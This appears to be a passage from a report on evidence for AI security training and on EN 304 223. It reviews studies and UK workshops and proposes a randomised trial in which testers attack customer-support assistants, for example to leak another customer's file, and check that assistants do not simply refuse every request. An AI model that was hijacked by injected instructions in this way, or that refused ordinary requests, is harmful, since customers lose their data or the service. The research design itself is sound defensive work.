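There appears to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether training, a checklist or a threat-modelling aid leads practitioners to build or run more secure AI systems. The nearest randomised trial, *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), studied the general public. Of 151 American adults, 76 took a three-minute lesson on threats such as AI-generated phishing, and then all 151 answered questions about what to do in various situations. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the results as 65.3% for those who took the lesson and 57.4% for the rest. That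 difference of about eight points is respectable for such a short lesson, but the trial did not test whether the effect lasted, and spotting a suspicious email is a different skill from securing a chatbot.

Other studies have weaker designs or a different purpose. In *TrainShield* (2026), people used a security-training tool for about two weeks and then rated it, with average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5. The study had no comparison group and did not measure behaviour. The capture-the-flag study by Kakkad and colleagues also measured opinions. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) tests two threat-modelling tools, one made for applications that contain language models, on two deliberately vulnerable applications. It compares tools rather than people, but its method would suit a trial of training because researchers who know an application's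 flaws can count how many each participant finds.

The UK government has tried training people in EN 304 223 itself. *Free training opportunity in cyber security of AI systems* (2026), from the consultancy Frazer-Nash, advertised two-hour workshops in March and April for people with little knowledge of the subject, with separate sessions for small businesses and for legal, data, procurement and security staff. Existing guidance serves several of these groups badly. DSIT's privacy notice, *AI cyber security training project* (2026), mentions participant surveys and a publishable report, and gives May 2026 as the project's expected end date. In June DSIT told Parliament that the workshops were complete and that it was using the findings to decide whether more guidance was needed. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

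The report may show what participants learned and which provisions confused them. It will not show whether the workshops led anyone to change their AI system unless the project also followed a comparison group, because people who volunteer for a two-hour session on a security standard may have been about to make changes anyway.

### What carries over to AI systems

The findings on attention and time pressure probably apply to AI, because they depend on how people work and not on passwords. A developer with a deadline will copy the nearest working example, whether it comes from ETSI's guide or a forum. A developer whose task description requires a test with hostile documents is more likely to run one than a colleague who once read that EN 304 223 requires testing. Limits on an agent's permissions closely resemble password storage, since a framework can grant access by default or withhold it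 until someone asks.

Experts agree on how to store a password, and a reviewer can check the code, but other parts of AI security have no equally clear answer. No developer can make a language model immune to prompt injection, so even a well-informed and well-instructed team may build an assistant that an attacker can hijack. The students also controlled all the relevant code, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool cannot retrain its model.

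The Cyber Essentials results are harder to apply to AI security. The scheme's controls are specific enough for an assessor to check, while many provisions of EN 304 223 leave the organisation to decide what is sufficient. Insurance claims would also be a poor measure, because a company may never discover that someone poisoned its training data.

### A trial that would answer the question

A useful trial would recruit companies about to release a support assistant that reads customers' attachments. Researchers would pick one team per company, so that colleagues in different groups could not share what they received, and randomly assign the teams to five groups.

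| Group | What the team receives |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing until the trial ends |
| Knowledge | EN 304 223, ETSI's guide and a two-hour workshop |
| Instruction | A written task to limit the assistant's permissions and test it with hostile documents, with no mention of the standard |
| Default | Starter software that blocks outgoing messages and other customers' files until someone grants access |
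| Incentive | Notice that a customer will ask for an independent test report before paying |

Three months later, independent testers would spend two days attacking each assistant without knowing which group it came from. The main outcome would be whether they could make it do something forbidden, such as reveal another customer's file. They would adapt their attacks to each system, because a fixed set would favour teams that had seen similar examples. The researchers would also give each assistant ordinary customer requests, to check that it was not secure merely because it refused everything. They would also ask the teams which standards they knew, and include an invented title to see whether any team said they recognised it.

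The number of teams per group depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of assistants that withstand the attacks in the two groups. If 30% did so in the comparison group and 50% in another, the trial would need about 90 teams in each group, or 450 altogether. That would be expensive. Researchers could start with individual freelancers who all build the same small assistant, as Naiakshina and colleagues did with passwords, and an effect as large as theirs would show up in a much smaller sample.

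If the knowledge group could name the standard but its assistants failed as often as the comparison group's, another awareness campaign would be a poor use of money. If the instruction or default group did better without having heard of EN 304 223, the most important people to reach with the standard might be those who write task descriptions and starter software. If only the incentive group did better, that would suggest focusing on buyers and insurers.

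DSIT could run a simpler version with its next round of workshops. Frazer-Nash described places as limited. If too many people apply, DSIT could allocate places by lottery and test the AI systems of both the people who won places and those still on the waiting list.
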